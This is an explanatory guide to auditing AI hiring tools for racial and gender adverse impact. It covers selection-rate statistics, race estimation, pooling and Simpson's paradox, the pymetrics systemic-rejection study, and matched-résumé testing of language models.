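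The Guidelines call for records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups: Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white. In its opinion on Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel calls "Asian" and "Hispanic" arbitrary and overbroad. That criticism partly supports collecting finer data, since an average for all Asian applicants can hide very different results for people of Indian and Vietnamese descent. Employers that want finer data need to offer detailed options from the start, which they can combine later, because they can't split a broad category after collecting the data.

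About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had no stated race, partly because employers could choose not to let the vendor ask. Leaving these applicants out can distort the impact ratio if, within a group, those who pass and those who fail are not equally likely to state their race, and there is little reason to assume they are. Suppose 60 of the 200 Black applicants who state their race pass, a rate of 30%, and White applicants pass at 40%. The ratio is 0.75. If another 100 Black applicants did not state their race and only 15 of them passed, the true Black rate is 75/300, or 25%, and the ratio is 0.63, assuming the White rate is right.

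An auditor cannot rule this out from the answers alone, but the tool's results are known for everyone, so the report should give the selection rate of people with no stated race separately. If it differs much from the rate for people who answered, the missing answers probably matter. The auditor can then recalculate the impact ratio under a few stated assumptions about the race of those who didn't answer, and report the range.

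Missing answers can also make groups too small to test. Bommasani and colleagues required at least 30 applicants with a stated race before they tested a position, so they had results for Black applicants in only 772 of 1,746 positions. They expect that this makes their count of positions with adverse impact too low.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

If applicants never stated their race, an auditor can estimate it. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at RAND developed for health data and which regulators have since used in lending. It starts from census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname, and updates them with where the person lives:

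*P(r | s, a)* = *P(r | s)* · *P(a | r)* / Σ *P(r′ | s)* · *P(a | r′)*.

Here *r* is a racial group, *s* the surname and *a* the area of the home address, and the sum runs over all groups. *P(a | r)* is the share of the group's national population that lives in that area. The following example uses invented figures:

1. Of all people with the applicant's surname, 60% are White, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups.
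2. The applicant's area is home to 1 in 10,000 White Americans, 5 in 10,000 Black Americans and 2 in 10,000 others.
3. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which add up to 2.3.
4. Dividing each by 2.3 gives a probability of 26% that the applicant is White, 65% that the applicant is Black and 9% for the other groups.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and address are unrelated, which is only roughly true. The method does fairly well for Hispanic and many Asian Americans, whose surnames are often distinctive. It does worse at telling Black from White Americans, who share many surnames, so the estimate depends heavily on the address. The formula will usually estimate that a Black applicant in a mostly White suburb is White. It is weak for American Indian and multiracial people, and can mislabel anyone who took a spouse's surname. It is also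 based on the population of residents, who may be quite different from the people who apply for a particular job, and it does not work for applicants abroad.

These errors can raise or lower the impact ratio. For example, if an audit assigns each person to the most probable group, the people it labels Black will come disproportionately from heavily Black neighborhoods. If Black applicants from those neighborhoods pass less often than Black applicants elsewhere, the audit exaggerates the gap in pass rates.

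The alternative is to count each person fractionally, so the applicant above adds 0.65 to the Black total and 0.26 to the White total. This keeps more of the information but can hide a gap. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and an area, and each has an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being White. If 50 are White and 20 of them pass, while 50 are Black and 15 of them pass, the true ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Fractional counting gives each group 50 applicants and 17.5 passes, so the estimated ratio is 1.00.

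Guessing race from location creates a further problem if the hiring tool also uses the address. Fabris and colleagues list workplace proximity among the factors that can disadvantage some racial groups, because discrimination has shaped where people live. A tool that favors short commutes uses the same input as the method that guesses race, and their errors will be related.

Auditors should therefore use estimates only as a fallback. Where some applicants did state their race, the auditor should run BISG on them, compare the estimates with their answers, and check how much the impact ratio changes. The audit should report estimated and stated race in separate tables. Inferring gender from first names raises similar but smaller problems. First names are a good guide for most English-speaking applicants, but a poor one for names like Jordan and for many transliterated names, and they can't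 show who is nonbinary.

### Three pools of applicants

With counts and labels in hand, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The ratio measures the size of the gap but not how easily it could have arisen by chance. The usual check is the two-sample z-test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants assessed in each group, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

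In a mid-sized pool, 240 of 600 White applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The combined rate is 300/800 = 0.375, so the denominator of *z* is √[0.375 × 0.625 × (1/600 + 1/200)] = 0.0395, and *z* is 0.10/0.0395, or 2.5. The table also includes a pool one-tenth that size and a very large one.

| | Mid-sized pool | Small pool | Large pool |
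|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants who pass | 240 of 600 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) |
| Black applicants who pass | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9,600 of 20,000 (48%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.59 to 0.95 | 0.36 to 1.57 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *z* | 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Below four-fifths? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No | Yes |
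| More Black applicants who would pass at the White rate | 20 | 2 | 400 |

In the mid-sized pool both measures point to adverse impact. Even here the interval is worth reporting, because it runs from 0.59 to 0.95. The data are good evidence of a gap but do not establish that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. (To get the interval, multiply and divide the ratio by *e* raised to the power 1.96 × √[(1 − *s*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *s*₂)/*x*₂], where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers who passed.)

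The ratio is just as low in the small pool, but the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage to a large advantage for Black applicants. The audit is therefore inconclusive, and reporting "no significant adverse impact" would be true but misleading. At the same rates, the pool would need about 480 people, roughly six times its current size, for *z* to reach 1.96. The audit report should give that figure and recommend collecting data for longer.

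The gap in the large pool is almost certainly real, but it may be too small to matter. The Guidelines still count a gap that passes the four-fifths rule if it is both statistically and practically significant, but they set no number for practical significance. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data a test will pick up small, idiosyncratic differences that may not merit legal action, and they note that courts look at both the size of an effect and its statistical significance. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, an article in the Oklahoma Law Review, argues that courts should require practical significance before a plaintiff's case can go forward. That would protect large employers from trivial findings, but the ratio is not the only way to judge whether a gap is trivial. A two-point gap in this pool means that 400 fewer people pass than would at the higher rate. Small gaps also compound,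 so six successive steps with a ratio of 0.96 leave an overall ratio of 0.78, which is below four-fifths.

When the two measures disagree, an audit should report the counts, both rates, the ratio with its interval, the *z* value and the shortfall in number of people, and explain the disagreement. A pass or fail verdict alone would omit information the reader needs.

A fixed model gives the same résumé the same score every time, so its decisions on these particular applicants involve no chance. In the significance test, auditors treat the applicants as a sample from a larger stream of similar people and judge whether the gap would probably persist as more of them apply.

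### Small numbers

The z-test relies on an approximation that breaks down when very few people pass or fail. Fisher's exact test avoids it by counting possibilities directly. If *m* people pass out of *N*, and a group has *n* members, the probability that exactly *k* of the people who pass belong to that group, when group makes no difference, is

*P(k)* = C(*n*, *k*) · C(*N* − *n*, *m* − *k*) / C(*N*, *m*),

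where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The p-value is the sum of *P(k)* over the observed result and every result that is no more likely.

Raghavan and Kim give an example of a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. But five hires can't split more evenly than three and two, so Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have produced apparent adverse impact against men instead.

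The same firm shows how little a test can detect in a pool this small. If it had hired four men and one woman, the p-value would have been 0.30. The p-value would have fallen below 0.05, to 0.03, only if the firm had hired no women. A nonsignificant result in such a pool is therefore almost no evidence of whether the process is fair. For the small pool in the table, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.59 and the z-test gives 0.42, neither of which is significant.

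Courts also accept the chi-squared test, which for two groups is another form of the z-test because its statistic is *z* squared. Fisher's test and the chi-squared test occasionally disagree near the threshold, so an auditor should choose one before looking at the results.

### Many comparisons

An audit that covers several groups, jobs and stages involves many tests, and some will be statistically significant by chance. With 20 independent tests of an even-handed process, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%.

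The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, but it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the findings on average rather than to prevent them all. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a limit of 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and counts that result and all those before it as findings.

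Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01, which leaves only the first. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three remain significant. In the pymetrics data, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

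The corrected figure is better for describing a whole system, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because an agency can pick out the positions that look worst. A rejected applicant's lawyer will also pick out those positions. An internal audit should therefore list every uncorrected finding for follow-up and apply the correction when summarizing them.

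Chance can also distort the impact ratio, because the benchmark is the group with the highest pass rate, however small that group is. If four of five American Indian applicants pass, their 80% rate becomes the benchmark, and every group with a pass rate under 64% falls below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor should set a minimum size for the benchmark group in advance and report what the ratios would be without it.

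### Race and gender together

Separate results for race and for gender can miss a gap that affects people in a particular combination of the two. In this example the tool assesses 100 people in each group:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 46 | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Black | 46 | 35 | 81 of 200 (40.5%) |
| Both | 96 of 200 (48%) | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | |

The impact ratio is 0.84 for Black applicants and also for women. Each comparison has a *z* of 1.5, so neither raises concern by either measure. But Black women pass at 35%, compared with 50% for White men, which gives a ratio of 0.70 and a *z* of 2.1.

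The Guidelines call for records by sex and by race but do not list combinations of the two. An employer that stores both answers for each applicant can calculate impact ratios for these combinations without collecting more data. Two sexes and five racial groups make ten combinations, which means nine comparisons with the one that has the highest rate, and some combinations will contain only a few people. Auditors should still publish the counts for these small groups so that they can be combined with later years' data.

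### Moving the cutoff

The same scores can produce very different impact ratios depending on where the employer sets the passing score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the average is 50 for White applicants and 47 for Black applicants.

| Cutoff | White selection rate | Black selection rate | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
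| 40 | 84% | 76% | 8 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 69% | 58% | 11 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50% | 38% | 12 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 16% | 10% | 6 | 0.61 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1 | 0.47 |

The same tool satisfies the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 45 and fails it at 50. As the cutoff rises, the impact ratio keeps falling, while the gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks. If the two groups are the same size, their scoring rates are 56% and 44%, a ratio of 0.79. An employer that interviews only people who score 60 or more has an actual ratio of 0.61, so a scoring rate in a vendor's audit can greatly understate the disparity at a selective employer.

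Raghavan and Kim question whether the impact ratio ranks cases sensibly. If 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants get a job, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, although the rates differ by half a percentage point. If 90% and 73% pass a screen, the ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the rule, although the rates differ by 17 points. In the second case, 10% of White applicants and 27% of Black applicants fail, so Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. When most applicants pass a screen, an audit should also report the ratio of failure rates.

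Significance tests also depend on the cutoff. By the z-test formula, detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 55% takes roughly ten times as many applicants as detecting a gap between 0.1% and 5.1%.

An employer could manipulate the audit by choosing a cutoff of 45 because its ratio passes comfortably, then having recruiters call people in order of score, even though the ranking still favors one group. An auditor who has the scores should calculate the ratio at a range of cutoffs, as in the table, and mark the cutoff that matches how far down the list recruiters actually went.

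### A rule of thumb mistaken for the law

The strange behavior of the four-fifths rule would matter less if people used it as its designers intended. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to guidance issued in California in 1972. According to an account from one of the drafting meetings, some participants wanted a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. They also wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff could not run one, so staff would calculate the ratio first and use it to decide whether anyone needed to run the test. Federal agencies adopted the rule to help them choose among cases, at a time when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. In their official commentary on the Guidelines, the agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition."

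Much software has since come to treat the four-fifths rule as a definition of disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), the earlier version of that paper, traces this change to a 2015 computer science paper by Feldman and colleagues, which defined "disparate impact" as a ratio of 0.8 or less. Under that definition, a low ratio is a finding of disparate impact rather than a reason to investigate, even for decisions outside employment. The definition also compares groups with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate. If 40% of White, 55% of Asian and 36% of Black applicants pass, the Black ratio is 0.90 against the White majority but 0.65 under the Guidelines, which would use the Asian rate.

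The threshold then spread through free software packages for checking models. The packages that Watkins and colleagues surveyed had at least 600,000 combined downloads by early 2022. The documentation for one, Aequitas, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as false positive rates. The instructions for pymetrics's package described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC." Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and at least one data scientist who noticed this used the 80% threshold from a rival package.

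The critics are right that the four-fifths rule does not settle whether an employer is liable. In 1988 the Supreme Court described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and federal appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a ratio below 0.8 was not enough to establish disparate impact, usually because the samples were small, and others in which a ratio above 0.8 did not protect the employer. The EEOC repeated the point for software in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a guidance document without the force of law. An employer could therefore still be liable for using a tool that its vendor advertises as "compliant with the four-fifths rule".

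Raghavan and Kim add that the threshold does more harm when developers build toward it. Vendors commonly test a model, remove the inputs that contribute most to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This can be a good-faith effort to reduce discrimination, but it can also be a way to deny plaintiffs an initial case without anyone asking why the gap arose or whether the model predicts good work.

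There is still a reasonable case for keeping the ratio. Anyone can calculate it, including a rejected applicant with no statistician, and it means the same thing in a pool of 80 as in one of 40,000. Significance tests depend on the size of the pool, so if they are used alone, a small employer can pass with a large gap while a big employer fails with a tiny one. Employers can also use the ratio to follow a tool from year to year, as long as the cutoff doesn't change. But the 0.8 pass mark should be dropped, because employers with ratios of 0.79 and 0.81 have the same problem, and both should look for its cause.

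## Deciding which jobs and employers to count together

An employer with many vacancies, or a vendor with many clients, has to choose which applications to add up before calculating an impact ratio. That choice can reverse the result. Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80 of 100 pass (80%) | 180 of 300 pass (60%) | 0.75 |
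| Job Y | 90 of 300 pass (30%) | 30 of 100 pass (30%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 170 of 400 pass (42.5%) | 210 of 400 pass (52.5%) | 1.24 |

In job X, group B's impact ratio is 0.75, and the gap is much too large to attribute to chance (*z* = 3.6). In job Y, the two groups pass at the same rate. When the two jobs are combined, group B passes more often than group A, and that gap is also statistically significant. An auditor who saw only the combined figures would conclude that if either group had grounds for complaint, it was group A.

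The reversal happens because a pooled selection rate is a weighted average, and the weights differ between groups:

*s(g)* = Σ *w(j | g)* · *s(g, j)*.

Here *w(j | g)* is the share of group *g*'s applications that go to job *j*, and *s(g, j)* is the group's selection rate in that job. Job X has much higher selection rates, and three-quarters of group B's applications went to it, so B's pooled rate is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.525. Only a quarter of group A's applications went to job X, so A's pooled rate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.425. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

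Pooling can also produce a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose both groups pass at 80% in job X and 30% in job Y, but three-quarters of group A apply for X and three-quarters of group B apply for Y. The pooled rates are then 67.5% and 42.5%, a ratio of 0.63, even though the tool passes both groups at the same rate within each job. The auditor might still ask why group B applies mostly for the job with the lower pass rate.

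### What pooling hid in the pymetrics data

Bommasani and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice, using pymetrics data on 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the positions ranged from warehouse labor to finance and from entry level to director. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

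The analysis first pooled all positions and then tested each one separately. A position counted as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
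|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

The pooled ratios comfortably satisfy the four-fifths rule. This is consistent with an earlier analysis of aggregate results by pymetrics's own researchers, which found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. Yet about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received more applications than average, partly because the significance test used to identify them detects gaps more easily in large pools.

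Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, discusses the difference in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026). She describes a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced, and says this is roughly the pattern she and her coauthors found. The pattern in the published figures appears less symmetrical. If large gaps in opposite directions had canceled out, many positions should show adverse impact against White applicants, but only four do. The average probably hid the large gaps in some positions mostly by combining them with small gaps in many others.

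Grouping positions by occupation hid adverse impact almost as much. In computing and mathematical jobs, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold, but 17% of the positions had adverse impact. The aggregate ratio fell below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants only in architecture and engineering, which included just eight positions with enough Black applicants to test.

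Black applicants sent 25.9% of their applications to such positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, mistakenly gives 25.9% as the share of applicants. Neither figure shows how many people lost a recommendation because of the gap. To estimate the gap's effect, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more applications to the flagged positions would have succeeded if every group had matched the success rate of the most successful group. They found 11,513 more from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants, or about 7% and 4% of all applications from those groups. The Asian total is larger because Asian applicants submitted about five times as many applications.

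Gender gaps were rare, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But when race and gender were combined, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Combining race and gender increases measured adverse impact partly because it creates smaller groups, which can set a high benchmark by chance.

Nobody knows why the gaps arose. Bana suspects that some game behavior acts as a proxy for race, and mentions a balloon-popping game that measures tolerance for risk. A friend pointed out to her that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She also notes that the models learn from each client's current employees, who may not be diverse. She says the study contains no causal evidence for either explanation.

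### How far the findings reach

Harver, which now owns the vendor pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026), and Marketplace could not reach the company for *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. The disagreement is about which applications to include in the calculation. As Lichtenberg observes, the study does not challenge pymetrics's arithmetic.

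The researchers have the better legal argument on that question. The EEOC's version of the Uniform Guidelines tells employers to keep information on adverse impact "for each job" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence*, 2000). Employers' advisers have mostly accepted the point. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *New Stanford Study Reveals Bias in AI Hiring Tools*, describes position-by-position analysis as the framework courts already apply. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, calls the study a landmark and warns of risks that are hard to see.

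In the blog post *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study* (2026), the recruiter placementist accepts that company-wide audits can hide discrimination in individual jobs, but objects that commentators have generalized a result about one game-based vendor to all hiring software. The objection is fair, since a résumé scorer uses quite different information. The pymetrics data also end in 2022, so they do not describe the company's current models.

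The data also have gaps that matter legally. Most applicants did not state their race. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London, so some of the flagged positions may fall outside Title VII. Bana raises the same objection to earlier research on pymetrics. The researchers also could not see whom the employers hired, or whether the applicants the models recommended would have done the job better than those they rejected. The study is therefore good evidence that pooling can hide adverse impact on a large scale, but it does not show which of those employers broke the law.

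HR Dive also reports that Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first screen and see how they fare. An employer that did this would learn something about the people its tool normally rejects.

### Choosing the pool

A reasonable unit for an audit is one job at one employer, under one version of the tool and one cutoff. If a chain hires cashiers for 20 stores with the same model and the same cutoff, the auditor can count them as one job and then check whether any store's results differ from the others. Two employers that share a model should have separate results, because they attract different applicants and each is responsible for its own hiring.

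Raghavan and Kim explain that a vendor cannot certify a model once for all its clients, because a model that selects applicants from two groups at equal rates in New York City may not do so in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. There may be no useful model that achieves equal rates in two different places. They also warn that a vendor can choose test data that improves the result without changing how the model treats real applicants, for instance by adding well-qualified members of a group whose selection rate looks low.

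Splitting the data too finely can hide a gap, as pooling can. In the mid-sized pool in the previous section, 240 of 600 White applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants passed, a significant gap with a *z* of 2.5. Suppose those people had applied for ten jobs, with 24 of 60 White and 6 of 20 Black applicants passing in each. Each job would have an impact ratio of 0.75 but a *z* of only 0.8, so an employer could report ten jobs and no significant findings. Raghavan and Kim note that this gives firms an incentive to use small datasets.

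An auditor can combine the evidence from several jobs without combining the counts. The Mantel-Haenszel test calculates how many members of a group would be expected to pass in each job if group made no difference, and adds up the differences between the expected and actual numbers. In a job with *N* applicants, of whom *m* pass and *n* belong to the group, the expected number is *nm*/*N*. If *k* is the number who actually pass, then

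*z* = Σ(*k* − *nm*/*N*) / √Σ*v*, where *v* = *n*(*N* − *n*)*m*(*N* − *m*) / [*N*²(*N* − 1)].

For the two jobs at the start of this section, the test works like this:

1. In job X, 260 of 400 applicants pass. Group B has 300 applicants, so 195 of them should pass. Only 180 do, which is 15 too few.
2. In job Y, 120 of 400 pass. Group B has 100 applicants, so 30 should pass, and 30 do.
3. The values of *v* are 17.1 and 15.8, so *z* = −15/√32.9 = −2.6.

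The test correctly finds a disadvantage for group B, even though group B has the higher pooled rate. For the ten small jobs, it gives a *z* of −2.5 for Black applicants by combining evidence that was spread across the separate results. However, gaps in opposite directions still cancel, so an auditor should also review the individual results and look closely at any job whose gap is much larger than the rest. Averaging the impact ratios would hide such jobs, since ten jobs at 0.95 and two at 0.60 average 0.89.

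Some tools have no obvious applicant pool. Raghavan and Kim describe software that searches the profiles on a job platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the denominator of the selection rate could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the same industry or everyone with suitable qualifications. The tool may pass under one definition and fail under another. The auditor should choose a definition before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report the ratio under the others.

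### Rejection by every employer

Testing each position separately still misses what happens to a person who applies to several. Employers that share a vendor may all be rejecting the same people, but none can see this in its own records. Bommasani and colleagues could detect such overlap because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID across all its clients.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome systemic rejection, and compare its rate with the rate they would expect if the decisions were independent. To calculate the expected rate, they multiply the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and average the results across applicants. If three positions had rejection rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, independent decisions would reject 0.5 × 0.4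 × 0.3 = 6% of applicants from all three. At pymetrics's average rejection rate of 42%, four independent decisions would reject roughly 3% of applicants from all four positions, compared with the observed 10%. The observed rate also exceeded the researchers' more precise baseline at every number of applications.

In a few cases, the explanation is that the same model scored an applicant twice and gave the same score each time. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer, but very few people encountered the same one twice. More often the models were different but used much of the same information, since 12 of the games were common to all positions and pymetrics reused each person's results. Someone who played badly once could have those results count against them for most of a year's job search.

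For comparison, the researchers used the 83,000 fictitious applications that the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large American companies. Résumés in that experiment generally did not go to several employers unchanged, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name, demographic signals and club memberships as coming from one person. Of the applicants constructed this way who had four applications, 28.9% got no callback, compared with the 33.3% expected if outcomes were independent. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with independence (*p* = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

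The comparison is limited because Kline, Rose and Walters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which left employers with few strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ, and employers with entirely separate methods would still tend to reject some of the same people. Some of the excess at pymetrics could reflect that agreement, but the study has no measure of applicant quality with which to estimate how much. The datasets also differ because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States and measured callbacks rather than passes at a first screen.

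A simulation gives a better idea of applicants' other options. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and got usable results for 939. Every one of them would have received recommendations from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to a more plausible set, which contained the models that had assessed the person in reality, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those. This set averaged 145 models per person, up from the 1.23 models that had assessed the average person in reality.

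When the researchers drew positions at random from these sets, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10. The exact figure of 25 depends on a few people whom very few models recommend, because 0.1% of 939 applicants is about one person. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, who can still reject it.

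The placementist post argues that almost no one in the data was rejected everywhere, since 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position and 0.02% applied to ten. Those figures are correct. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the 4% of them who were rejected from all ten amount to about 20 people. But 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, which is roughly 3,600 people. Many of the other applicants presumably also applied elsewhere, through systems that pymetrics could not see.

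Total rejection is not in itself unlawful, but a vendor can calculate the observed and expected rates from its own records, and auditors of a vendor should request both rates by race and gender. Before buying, an employer can at least ask whether its competitors use the same model, how long the vendor reuses an applicant's results, and whether a rejected applicant may retake the assessment.

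## Testing a tool with matched applications

An auditor who has no applicant records cannot calculate an impact ratio, but can still run a matched-application test on any tool that accepts trial applications. The auditor submits copies of each application that differ only in their signals of race or gender, then compares the results. The method works for résumé scorers and language models that rate candidates, but not for game-based assessments like those from pymetrics, because the model receives only a record of how someone plays and there is no name to change.

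Social scientists have used matched applications to test human employers for at least fifty years. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under distinctively White or Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the callback rates as about 9.7% for White names and 6.5% for Black names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in the later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters.

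Software is easier to test than an employer. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, but a tool normally scores each application separately, and an auditor can submit thousands in a day.

### Designing the test

The auditor starts with the jobs the employer uses the tool for, and with base résumés that resemble those of its real applicants. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. Most other researchers use public résumé collections or write their own résumés.

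The base résumés should include plenty of borderline candidates. If they are all so strong that the tool passes them under any name, the test will find no gap, even if one exists among applicants near the cutoff. It also helps to include unsuitable candidates. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, include them in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* to check whether a tool wrongly promotes unqualified people from one group.

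An audit needs many names for each group, because a model can respond to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked both as common names of White American men. With one name per group, an auditor could mistake this kind of preference for racial bias. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 pairs of first and last names for each combination of race and gender, drawn from North Carolina's voter file. They then asked each model to state the applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. Auditors should copy this check, since a tool that does not infer race or gender from the names will pass the test.

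A version with no name is also useful. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. An auditor who compared only the Black names with the nameless version would have reported a racial penalty, when the ratings fell for all three groups.

Nothing else about the application should change, but replacing the name is not enough. Gaebler and colleagues also replaced pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Keita and colleagues deliberately changed more than that. They completed 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each, and gave the male versions adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions adjectives like "empathetic." All five of their models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. They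 then tested 300 of the résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives and similar phrases accounted for the rest. Varying the descriptions is realistic, because people do describe men and women differently, but it does not isolate the effect of gender.

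If a language model writes the base résumés, Yashwant and colleagues recommend scoring them with a model from a different family, because a model may give higher scores to writing in its own style.

The auditor should run the tool with the same prompt, settings and cutoff as the employer. Some tools give different answers to identical requests, so the auditor should also submit a sample of unchanged résumés twice. If 5% of those decisions change, then a change in about 5% of decisions when only the name differs could also be noise.

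### An example with 500 résumés

Suppose an auditor submits 500 base résumés, each once with a White name and once with a Black name, and gets these results:

| | Passes with the Black name | Fails with the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the White name | 200 | 42 |
| Fails with the White name | 22 | 236 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. The tool passes 242 of the 500 résumés with White names (48.4%) and 222 with Black names (44.4%). The average effect of the name is 4.0 percentage points.
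2. Only the 64 résumés with different results contain evidence of a gap. If race made no difference, they should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even: *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts. Here *z* = (42 − 22)/√64 = 2.5, which is statistically significant.
3. The standard error of the gap is √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*, where *n* is the number of résumés. That comes to 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points.

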